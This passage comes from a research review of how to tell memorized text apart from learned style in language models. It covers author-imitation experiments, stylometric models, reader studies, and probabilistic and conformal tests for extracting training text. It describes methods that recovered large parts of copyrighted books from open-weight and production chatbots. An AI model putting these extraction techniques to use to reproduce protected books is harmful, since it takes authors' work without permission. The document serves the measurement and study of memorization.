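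The raw counts need adjusting because they cover different numbers of review pairs. The human baseline compares three of each person's reviews with three others, which makes nine pairs. For each prompt, a model wrote two reviews per person and the researchers compared each with three samples, which makes six pairs. The reviewers repeated a sentence about once in every 16 pairs, while Gemini copied more than one sentence per pair, 18 to 19 times the human rate. After the adjustment, DeepSeek, which Gupta and Ishihara place below the human baseline, is roughly level with it. The baseline also makes the models look better because it comes from people chosen for being consistent.

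Copying very likely helped Gemini pass, but the published totals don't prove it. They give pass rates and match counts per model, not per review, so they don't show whether the reviews that passed were the ones with the most copying. Two results provide indirect evidence. Gemini's distance from a reviewer tended to be smaller when its review shared more words with the samples (a rank correlation of −0.41), a pattern no other model showed. In a separate test, a classifier trained to identify the source of a review mislabeled Gemini's reviews as human more often than any other model's. Deleting the copied sentences and scoring the rest would be a more direct check. If the rest still passed, Gemini would have imitated the reviewers as well as copied from them.

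The reuse is prompt copying, not evidence of memorization from training. Gupta and Ishihara call the samples "training texts" and describe the reuse as memorization, but the samples were in the prompt and nobody trained the model on them for the experiment. Gemini's original training data may have included the reviews, since the collection dates from 2017, but the model could copy them from the prompt either way.

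Gupta and Ishihara compared each generated review only with the samples in its prompt. Their experiment could be extended to test for memorization by also comparing each output with the same person's other three reviews, which were not in the prompt. Exact matches well above the within-author rate would be hard to explain unless the model had memorized those reviews.

The other five models mostly belong in the cell for failed imitation. On average, four of them were farther from the samples than two randomly chosen reviewers are from each other, and Claude was about as far. Gupta and Ishihara suggest two explanations for the low overlap. The more natural one is that the models failed to pick up the recurring phrases that make these reviewers recognizable, which agrees with what Zeng and Nini found for GPT-4o. The other is that the models reproduced the reviewers' habits without copying, which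 is hard to accept given pass rates between 0% and 2.5%.

Even those low rates probably overstate how well the models imitate typical reviewers. Five of the six models came closer to the style of reviewers whose samples were more alike, and every reviewer in the experiment was unusually consistent. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately kept the prompts simple because they had lazy fraudsters in mind. They cite an attack on authorship tests that used open models and, in its best case, succeeded at impersonation 78% of the time.

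### A screen for memorized stories

When a prompt contains only a summary of a text, long matches with that text are more likely to come from the model's weights. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) checked for overlap in this situation in *StoryScope*, a study of whether narrative choices, such as flashbacks and subplots, distinguish human fiction from machine fiction. They had a model turn each of 10,272 published short stories into a writing prompt, then gave the prompts to five models. Recited passages would have put human prose into the machine-written stories, so they compared each generated story with the human story behind its prompt.

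The screen had two rules. An *exact* match required at least one shared 13-gram. A *near-verbatim* match required shared 8-grams covering at least 5% of the text, at least four distinct shared 8-grams, and an identical passage of at least 30 tokens. Both rules counted only overlap beyond that in shuffled controls, which apparently paired generated stories with the wrong human stories. This excludes phrases that any two pieces of fiction might share.

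| Model | Stories flagged by the exact rule | Stories flagged by the near-verbatim rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 119 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44 | 7 |

The screen flagged 352 of 50,672 comparisons (0.70%), with rates from 0.43% for Kimi to 1.17% for Gemini. The total equals the sum of the exact-rule column, so the near-verbatim rule added no cases. It could hardly have added any, because any identical passage of 30 tokens contains eighteen 13-grams. Despite its name, the near-verbatim rule picks out the more extensive exact copies. Neither rule would flag a story copied with one word changed in every eight, so 0.70% is a rate for exact copying only.

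One shared 13-gram would be weak evidence if the search covered a whole training corpus, but here each story had a single counterpart. Under the bound that Merrill and colleagues used, $|C|\,q^n$, searching one short story instead of the Pile allows a minimum match length about 14 tokens shorter for the same risk of an accidental match. A sensible minimum therefore depends on how much text the researcher searches.

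The flagged cases also cluster in a way that points to memorization. The 352 flags involved only 169 prompts, whereas flags distributed at random would have involved almost 350. The strongest cases were famous or much reprinted works, including *The Yellow Wallpaper*, *Heart of Darkness* and *The Call of Cthulhu*. Several models evidently recited from the same stories. Russell and colleagues call this a sensitivity check and say that overlap does not prove a story was in the training data. A prompt that summarizes a famous story may also contain some of its wording, and in describing their rules, the researchers don't mention subtracting phrases already in the prompt.

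The copying barely affected the researchers' own results. When they dropped all 169 prompts, their narrative classifier's accuracy score moved from 93.18 to 93.23 out of 100. The screen is more useful here as an estimate of how rarely current models recite a source when given only its premise. It doesn't measure how well the models imitated anyone, because the researchers did not score the stories for resemblance to particular authors.

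### Style that carries over to unseen books

So far, the joint test has mostly detected copying. Evidence that a model has learned a style needs to come from text it could not have copied, such as a book by the same author that was excluded from its training data.

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained small models from scratch, each on the work of one author. The eight authors were Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. Each model used a scaled-down GPT-2 architecture and trained on 643,041 tokens from all but one of its author's books. The researchers measured how well every model predicted the withheld books. They repeated the experiment with ten random choices of book and training passages.

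The measure was *cross-entropy loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better prediction. In every run, each author's withheld book had its lowest loss under the model trained on that author, so choosing the model with the lowest loss matched every book to its author.

Training from scratch avoids a problem in Hicke and Mimno's work with Llama 3, whose training data may already have included the withheld novels. Each of these models was trained only on its own author's writing. The models were also unlikely to reproduce that writing verbatim. Training stopped when the loss on the training text reached 3.0, which gives a typical token a probability of about 5% and a typical 50-token passage a probability of around $10^{-65}$. An average can hide a few memorized sentences, but in general these models had learned something that helped with an unseen book without being able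 to repeat the books they were trained on.

The models learned more than style. Melville's *Mardi* appears in the book list as two separate volumes, so when one was withheld, the other half of the novel was still available for training. Twain's list includes both *Tom Sawyer* and *Huckleberry Finn*, which share characters. Shared names and settings would help a model predict a withheld book even if it had learned nothing about how the author writes sentences.

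Stropkay and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They trained new models on text with some of the information removed:

| What the model could see | Authors reliably told apart |
|---|---|
| All words | 8 of 8 |
| Content words only | 6 of 8 |
| Function words only | 5 of 8 |
| Parts of speech only | 3 of 8 |

Five authors out of eight is a much weaker result than a perfect score, but it is better evidence of style because function words depend little on plot or setting. With parts of speech alone, the average effect was not distinguishable from zero, which fits the earlier finding that most sentence templates are shared among authors.

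The other check used the Oz books, which Baum began and Thompson continued. The fifteenth came out under Baum's name, but scholars now attribute it to Thompson. Models trained on her undisputed Oz books predicted it better than models trained on his. Both sets of models were trained on Oz books, so the shared setting cannot explain the difference. Each set also predicted its own author's non-Oz book better than the other set did.

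The difficulty of separating manner from matter can be put as a formula, as Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, do. Let $C_a$ be the distribution of things that author $a$ writes about, and let $S_a(t \mid c)$ be the probability that the author would express content $c$ as text $t$. What anyone can observe is the mixture

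$$T_a(t) = \int S_a(t \mid c)\, dC_a(c)$$

A model trained on Vane's novels learns from $T_a$, so it may learn her subjects, such as ferries and fathers, along with her way of building sentences. The researchers argue that models reproduce passages because they learn the content. The formula also suggests a better test than "write like Vane", which is to request content she never wrote about and check that the output covers it.

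Their method tries to weaken the content before the model learns the style. A language model first rewrites the author's passages as plain statements. The researchers train a small add-on to the main model (a LoRA adapter) on these statements and find the $k$ directions in the model's internal activations that the add-on depends on most. If the columns of $V$ are those directions and $x$ is an activation, they replace it with

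$$x' = x - VV^{\top}x$$

and train a second add-on on the original passages. They report that the outputs matched the authors' styles more closely than those of competing methods, copied less from the training passages and kept better to the requested content.

The change reduced copying but increased resemblance to the author, which is good evidence that a model's output can resemble an author's writing without depending mainly on stored passages. The method separates the two only approximately, because a plain statement may keep some of the author's vocabulary and the method removes just the strongest directions in selected parts of the model.

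### What readers preferred

Embeddings and losses are indirect measures of what a reader notices. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked readers directly. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task. The writers and models received the same instructions: 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style, and a summary of a real passage to recreate.

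The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to produce the excerpt from the description. They excluded the passage that everyone would later recreate from this training.

Readers then compared a human and a machine version without knowing which was which. When judging style, they could also see the author's original. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the machine version.

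| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Style, trained writers | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Style, general readers | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| Quality, trained writers | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Quality, general readers | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Trained writers strongly rejected the prompted models' imitations and strongly preferred those of the fine-tuned models. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. If the fine-tuned passages were new, these results are the best evidence in the literature for a close style match without long overlap (the top left cell of the table). The passages were compared with other imitations, so the preference for them does not show that readers took them for the author's own.

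The overlap check is weaker than the evidence from readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues report ROUGE-L scores of 0.16 to 0.23 between the generated passages and the originals, about what the gloves sentence scores against Vane's. The originals were kept out of fine-tuning, so a low score against them doesn't rule out copying from the books the model trained on. A copied 20-word sentence would also add at most about 0.05 to the score of a 400-word passage.

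The researchers compared outputs with the authors' complete works and say that the models reproduced little of them word for word. They also regenerated any passage that contained verbatim snippets of the original, which they say was rare. This was a reasonable way to make sure that readers judged new text, but it means the final passages can't be used to measure how often the models copied. Finally, GPT-4o repaired grammar and awkward phrasing, which could have broken up other matches.

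One of their examples shows why people doing the same task make a good control. The passage from Colson Whitehead's *The Underground Railroad* and the fine-tuned model's version both begin "Valentine farm is a delusion" and go on to mention "murder, theft, and cruelty". Anyone checking for memorization would notice these matches, but one of the human writers began with the same five words, and another used the same list of crimes. The model and the writers all worked from a summary of the passage, which is the most likely source of the shared wording.

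The 150 human imitations therefore provide the baseline that studies of n-gram novelty lack. In them, competent writers imitate the same author from the same instructions. If the fine-tuned passages shared no more long runs of text with the authors' books than the human imitations do, the case for learned style would be much stronger.

It would still be unclear when the model learned the style. The gain from fine-tuning did not depend on how much text an author had published, although the material ranged from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami. Perhaps a model needs little text to learn a style. GPT-4o may also have been trained on all these authors' work before fine-tuning, in which case fine-tuning mostly brought out styles it had already learned. The result is also based on only 30 generated passages, one per author.

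### How to run a joint test

Put together, these studies suggest a procedure that a researcher could follow with any model that accepts prompts.

1. Choose authors by a rule fixed in advance, and include some who are obscure. Each should have work from before and after the model's training cutoff. Consistent writers are easier to imitate, so report how consistent the chosen ones are.
2. Collect the reference texts in separate sets: the full prompt, the author's earlier work, the later work, and whatever is known of the training data. Search the prompt first and set aside its matches, including any that come from a content summary.
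3. Measure at least two baselines. One is the overlap between the author's later and earlier work, which shows how much the author repeats. The other is the overlap in imitations by people who received the same prompt. Use the same number and length of texts as for the model, or correct for the difference.
4. Set the minimum match length from the baselines before looking at the model's output, for example at the length that only one baseline text in a hundred exceeds. This takes several hundred texts. Add a rule based on edit distance that does not itself require a long identical run.
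5. Ask for content that the author never wrote about. Score every output for style and overlap and count how many fall in each of the four cells. Then delete the matching passages and score the style again.
6. Report the sampling settings, the longest matches with their sources, and every output, including those discarded. Small samples prove little here. If a model copies in 9% of its outputs, there is still about a 6% chance of seeing no copies in 30.

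When a model's training data is secret, even all six steps will leave some errors, because the search may miss the source. For example, Vane could have published an early version of a chapter in a magazine that no index covers, and a model that reproduced it from memory would appear to have produced original text.

The model may have trained on part of the later novel that the researcher treats as unseen. Novels can appear before publication as extracts, review copies or instalments, and companies do not always say exactly when they stopped collecting training data. The model's memorized matches with that novel would then look like ordinary stylistic habit, so the researcher would set the minimum length for counting a match as memorized too high and miss real memorization elsewhere.

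Hidden prompts cause the opposite error. A chatbot service may add search results or stored documents to a user's request without displaying them. A passage the model copied from this material would then look memorized. Using the model through an API with search turned off reduces this risk, but an outsider cannot inspect everything the company adds.

Missing sources and contaminated controls both make copied text look like imitation. For a closed model, a close style match with little overlap is therefore weaker evidence of imitation than it seems. A long match with a known book is stronger evidence that the words are not new, even when nobody outside the company can tell how the model got them.

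## Extraction tests checked against text the model has never seen

An extraction test lets researchers look for memorized text without waiting for the model to copy something in its ordinary output. They give the model the beginning of a passage that was, or may have been, in its training data and measure how strongly it favours the original continuation. Predictable wording or a revealing prompt can produce the same preference, so researchers also need to run the test on comparable passages that the model cannot have seen.

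### The standard test

In the usual version, called *discoverable extraction*, the researcher splits a 100-token passage from the training data in half and prompts the model with the first 50 tokens (the prefix). The passage counts as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens, generated by greedy decoding, exactly match the second half (the suffix). The extraction rate is the share of tested passages that are extracted. Other studies have used prefixes of up to 500 tokens or split passages into 32-token halves.

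Developers have published such rates when releasing models, for example in the 2024 reports on Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that these rates depend on greedy decoding, which can miss a passage because of a single token. In one of their tests, Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix correctly. The next correct token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding selected a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Had the correct token been selected, every later token of the true suffix would have been the most probable. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step gave a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole suffix.

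### From yes or no to a probability

*Probabilistic extraction* can find that 16.2% without running the model thousands of times. The program feeds the model the entire 100-token passage once. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the true text up to that point. The program takes the probability of each true token in the 50-token suffix and multiplies these 50 values. For top-40 sampling, it first sets the probability of all but the 40 most likely tokens at each position to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

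If the suffix has probability $q$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-q)^n$. To reach a chance of at least $c$, a user needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-q)}$$

attempts. For the Pythia passage, 17 attempts give a 95% chance. Hayes and colleagues confirmed the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each and counting the matches.

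They then tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes under greedy decoding. With top-40 sampling, the rate rose with the number of attempts until it levelled off at 9.04%. Under greedy decoding, Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but under sampling its rate was lower at every number of attempts.

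Greedy rates can also overstate how much memorized text users see. If an email counts as extracted only when it is 99.9% certain to appear at least once in repeated attempts, Pythia 2.8B needs about 170 attempts per email to match its greedy rate.

Allowing unlimited attempts makes a test of memorization too lenient. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, top-40 sampling could in principle have produced 10.4% of the 50-token Wikipedia suffixes they used as unseen text. Hayes and colleagues checked their own method on unseen text, using 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset. They found that 4.4% of suffixes from the Enron emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing in 500,000 attempts, compared with 0.3% of those from the unseen emails. The gap is large, but it may not be due only to training, because spam differs from office email in many other ways.

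### Measuring a single book

An average over random passages says little about any one work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore ran probabilistic extraction along the whole length of individual books. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. Starting at the beginning of a book, they scored a 100-token passage, moved forward ten characters, scored the next, and so on to the end. If $L$ is the length of the book in characters and $\text{span}(s)$ is the set of characters in suffix $s$, then

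$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{L}\left|\bigcup_{s:\,q(s)\ge\tau}\text{span}(s)\right|$$

is the share of the book that lies in at least one suffix with a probability of $\tau$ or more. Each character lies in about twenty overlapping suffixes and needs only one of them to qualify, so coverage is usually higher than the share of suffixes that qualify.

The researchers counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares the first *Harry Potter* novel with *Sandman Slim*, the novel that Llama continued with new narration.

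| Model and book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

For Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, though many had more than 10%. These proportions don't generalize to Books3 as a whole, because the researchers drew only half the books at random and chose the others to include popular, obscure and litigated titles.

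One control test ran the Llama models on novels published in 2025. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no suffix had a probability as high as $10^{-15}$, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Another test ran Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only four short stretches had a probability above 0.1%. They included passages from the King James Bible and a quotation from a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably seen elsewhere.

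The 0.1% threshold therefore produced hardly any false positives, but it was a trillion times higher than any score in the unseen novel. A passage with a probability of one in a million would not count as memorized, even though no comparable unseen passage had a probability close to that high.

### Setting the threshold from unseen passages

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues derive the threshold from the unseen passages themselves. The researcher first fixes the whole procedure, including the model, the prompts, the decoding rule and the score. The passage under test is the *candidate*. The *controls* are $N$ passages known to be absent from the training data, even as near-copies, and chosen to resemble the candidate in source, format and length. All of them go through the same procedure. If the controls are $W_1, \dots, W_N$, the *conformal p-value* of a candidate $s$ is

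$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{\,i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\,\}}{N+1}$$

The candidate's p-value is the share of all $N+1$ scores (the $N$ control scores and the candidate's own) that are at least as high as the candidate's. For a target false-positive rate $\alpha$, let $K$ be $\alpha(N+1)$ rounded down to a whole number. The threshold is the $K$-th highest control score, and the researcher claims memorization only for candidates that score strictly above it. The certified false-positive rate is $K/(N+1)$.

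Suppose Hester Vane also writes a newspaper column, and a model's training data includes her columns up to 2023. A researcher takes one 50-token suffix from each of 19 later columns to use as controls. The three highest control scores are $10^{-12}$, $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-16}$. With a target rate of 10%, $K$ is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the threshold is the second-highest score, $10^{-15}$. Here are four invented candidates from the earlier columns.

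| Candidate's score | Controls scoring at least as high | p-value | Claim of memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Yes |
| $10^{-14}$ | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | Yes |
| $10^{-15}$ | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | No, because it ties with the threshold |
| $10^{-20}$ | 9 | 10/20 = 0.50 | No |

With 19 controls, the researcher could not use a target of 1%, since $K$ would be zero. That takes at least 99 controls.

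If a candidate was not in the training data, its score is drawn in the same way as the 19 control scores. It is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks, so it has a 2/20 chance of landing in the top two. Ties can only make false claims rarer.

This argument requires the 20 scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that if the candidate was not in the training data, shuffling the labels on the scores leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The distribution can have any shape. But exchangeability would fail if Vane wrote about her childhood until 2023 and about tax law afterwards, or if the researcher picked earlier passages because people often quote them.

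The certified rate is an average over all the sets of controls the researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and $K = 5$, it is 0.1%. The true rate for a particular set will be between 0.03% and 0.2% in 95% of cases, and above the certified rate in 44%. The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1% should expect about five false claims.

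Running the same procedure on controls also exposes prompts that give away the answer. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a test that searches for an odd string of tokens that makes a model produce a given sentence. If the string is shorter than the sentence, the sentence counts as memorized. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tried a slightly altered version on Llama 2 13B. It succeeded for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. The search found a 22-token prompt for Brunson's 23-token sentence, and the prompt contained several of the sentence's words.

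### Wikipedia entries on either side of the cutoff

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues applied the conformal test to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 from 2024 entries, which were not. Every prompt was 50 tokens long. The table adds results for 50-token suffixes to the earlier 10-token greedy results. The *false-positive floor* is the lowest false-positive rate the controls can certify for greedy decoding.

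| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy matches, training passages | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold for a certified rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With a single-token suffix, greedy decoding produces a match for 65% of training passages and 58% of unseen ones, so the two groups are barely distinguishable. With a 50-token suffix, almost no unseen passages match.

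The last two rows show why longer suffixes work better. The model completes some unseen ten-token suffixes with near certainty, so a candidate needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out from unseen text. Unseen 50-token suffixes almost never get a substantial probability, so a candidate can stand out with a probability of one in 100,000. Researchers can therefore attribute a larger share of passages to memorization as suffixes get longer, although the number of greedy matches falls.

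A control dated after the cutoff could still contain text the model had seen. The researchers found older text in 12 of the 5,000 controls, including the only one that the model reproduced at 50 tokens. Removing these 12 raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, where the highest-scoring control sets the threshold. Such contamination hides memorization. It may also affect reports that models can complete text they never trained on, because the training data may have contained near-copies of some of that text.

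Poor matching can cause the opposite error, an overestimate of memorization. New Wikipedia entries often cover recent people and events, which would be harder for a model to predict even if it had memorized nothing. That would make the threshold too low. The published rates don't show how large this effect is.

### A later book by the same author

The paper's most useful experiment for separating memorization from style compares whole books. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a book that the same author published after the training cutoff. They scored every passage of both books with the sliding procedure from the 2025 study, again with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. They set the threshold at the highest score in the unseen book, rounded up to the next power of ten. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

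| Author | Book in the training data | Unseen control | Threshold | Coverage above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Brown | *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% |
| Suzanne Collins | *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates | *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% |
| Joseph Finder | *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | Practically none |

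These thresholds are very small because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. A suffix with a probability of $10^{-21}$ has an average token probability (the geometric mean) of 38%, and one at $10^{-27}$ has 29%. The model can therefore guess the most predictable stretch of an unseen Dan Brown novel fairly easily, one token at a time.

The model has probably learned something of how Brown writes, since Stropkay and colleagues showed that small models trained on one author predict that author's other books better. That knowledge should raise the probability of his sentences in both novels, including the new one, which sets the threshold. Brown's two novels also belong to one series, as do Collins's, so recurring characters and settings help with both books in each pair. The passages that make up the 68.5% all got higher probabilities than anything in the new novel, which is hard to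 explain by style alone.

The model trained on *Killer Instinct*, but the book's scores were almost indistinguishable from those of the unseen Finder novel, and only one passage cleared the threshold. This negative result is valuable because if the method simply favoured older books, or any book in the training data, *Killer Instinct* should have scored clearly higher than the unseen novel. A book can evidently be in the training data without this procedure detecting it.

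### How firm the book thresholds are

The book test has no certified false-positive rate. Neighbouring passages share most of their text, so the researchers could not treat the thousands of control scores as independent draws. Each threshold is the highest value measured in one book, so that book has no false positives by construction.

A threshold that depends on one passage may be unstable. When the researchers repeated the test with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold fell from $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-22}$ for Brown's pair and from $10^{-24}$ to $10^{-36}$ for Coates's. A smaller model should be worse at predicting unseen text, but such an uneven drop suggests that the exact values depend heavily on a few unusual sentences.

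Different controls can also give much higher values. With prompts of 200 tokens or more, one passage in *Great Big Beautiful Life* scored between $10^{-16}$ and $10^{-15}$. The longer prompts make that figure hard to compare with the ones in the table, but the main result for *The Da Vinci Code* would hold even with a threshold near that value. Passages scoring at least $10^{-16}$, five orders of magnitude above the novel's own threshold, still cover 55.6% of it. With the same margin, coverage is 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

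A second unseen book by each author would allow a better check. Researchers could set the threshold from one unseen book and measure the coverage of the other, which should be close to zero. Any coverage they found would roughly estimate the false positives that the present design cannot measure.

The match between the books is also imperfect. More than twenty years separate the two Brown novels, and a writer's habits can change in that time. The model may also have learned a lot about *The Da Vinci Code* from reviews, plot summaries and discussions, which were all over the web when Meta collected its training data. The new novel came out later. The model could therefore predict some names and events in the older book without having memorized its text. This might lift borderline passages over the threshold, but it can hardly explain a 50-token suffix that the model completes with near certainty.

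Quotations from earlier texts can also distort the control. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama predicts well, and leaving those lines in would have pushed the threshold far too high. The researchers searched for the sources of the highest-scoring control passages, with help from the AI model Claude, and removed a passage only after a person confirmed that it came from an earlier text. Any quotation they missed would raise the threshold and make the results too cautious.

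They did not remove quotations from the books in the training data, however. *We Were Eight Years in Power* contains the biblical passages and the Obama quotation that Phi 4 could complete without training on the book, so some of its 31.3% coverage must come from text Coates quotes. The passages Phi 4 completed were short, so his own prose probably accounts for most of the figure. But for a book built largely from quotations, coverage would be a poor measure of how much of the author's writing a model had stored.

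### Memorized passages that nobody could obtain

Because a model may never output a passage it has memorized, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues call a passage *extractably memorized* only if it meets two conditions. Its score must clear the threshold from the matched comparison, and a fixed procedure must produce it with high probability (95% in their examples) within a realistic number of attempts.

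The budget of 100,000 attempts is illustrative. It applies to each passage separately, and every attempt starts from the 50 tokens before the passage in the book. With this budget, a passage needs a probability of about 0.00003, or an average of 81% per token. The table shows how much of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B under different standards. The beam search in the table returned 800 continuations of each prompt, using about as much compute as 20 samples.

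| Standard | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Exact match in the top beam-search result | 6.1% |
| Exact match among all 800 beam-search results | 10.4% |
| Exact match within 100,000 samples | 12.3% |
| Match with up to five token edits within 100,000 samples | 18.7% |
| Exact suffix at least five orders of magnitude above the threshold | 55.6% |
| Exact suffix above the threshold | 68.5% |

Every row describes the same weights, book and prompt length. Reporting that the model memorized 6% of the novel or 69% of it would be correct, depending on the procedure used. An extraction rate applies to one set of prompts, one decoding rule, one definition of a match and one budget, and does not measure everything a model has stored.

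The number of attempts doesn't fully describe an extraction budget, because a passage that one method can't feasibly extract may take another method little computation. Beam search recovered word-for-word passages covering 1.8% of the book that random sampling would probably have missed in 100,000 attempts.

Even the highest extraction figure doesn't count all the memorized text. In the 2025 study, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 25 tokens to as many as 800, and Llama reproduced more of the books it had trained on. The gains shrank as the prompts grew, and large parts of some books still could not be extracted. Coverage of the unseen *Great Big Beautiful Life* remained at zero apart from the copyright notice, with the rest of the text far below the threshold, so the gains on the training books came from memorized text.

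### Books from production models

Users of commercial chatbots usually cannot see token probabilities, so outside researchers have to judge these models by the text they return. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from each book, had the model continue it at length and compared the whole output with the original. Newer versions have since replaced all four models.

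Their score is the share of a book's words that appear in the output in order and in long, nearly exact passages. The program first joins matching stretches separated by only a few words, then keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. The table gives the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
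| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Claude also returned at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other tests recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. Randomly chosen books would presumably have given lower figures. Small percentages can still mean a lot of text, since 4.0% of *Harry Potter* is about 3,200 words.

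Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the models. They used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. The scores also reflect each company's safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4.0% score is very weak evidence of how much of the later chapters it memorized.

The researchers included one unseen novel, published in July 2025, but never ran the long continuation on it because all four models failed to continue its opening even roughly. This control is much weaker than the same-author comparison, and most of the evidence of memorization comes from the length of the matches. If every token had a probability of 38%, as in the most predictable stretch of the unseen Brown novel, an exact 100-word match would have a probability of around $10^{-57}$. Allowing small gaps between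 matching stretches raises that probability, but not nearly enough to make coincidence a plausible explanation for passages of several thousand words.

Much of the remaining output was new prose that used the books' characters, events and themes. Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote its own version of the first encounter with the Others, the novel's icy monsters, and scored zero. It wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees", which shares its first five words with George R. R. Martin's "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood". A rule that accepts five-word matches could count that as extraction, while the 100-word rule ignores it. Neither rule can determine whether GPT-4.1 had partly memorized Martin's sentence or wrote an ordinary one for the same scene. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the probability of those words with the probabilities of similar sentences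 in a book the model had never seen, and the companies behind these chatbots do not provide those probabilities.

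## What retraining and inspecting models shows about memory and generalization

Extraction tests compare a passage with other passages, but researchers who control a model's training can compare the model with one that never saw the passage. They remove the passage from the training data, retrain from scratch and check whether the new model still produces it. If it does, the original model may not have needed to see the passage to produce it either. Training a large model is expensive, so most of these experiments use small ones.

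### Training with and without a text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score. Let $A(S)$ be the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from a data set $S$, and let $M$ be the share of tokens in a document $x$ that a model predicts correctly, given the true text before each one. The *counterfactual memorization* of $x$ is

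$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'), x)\big]$$

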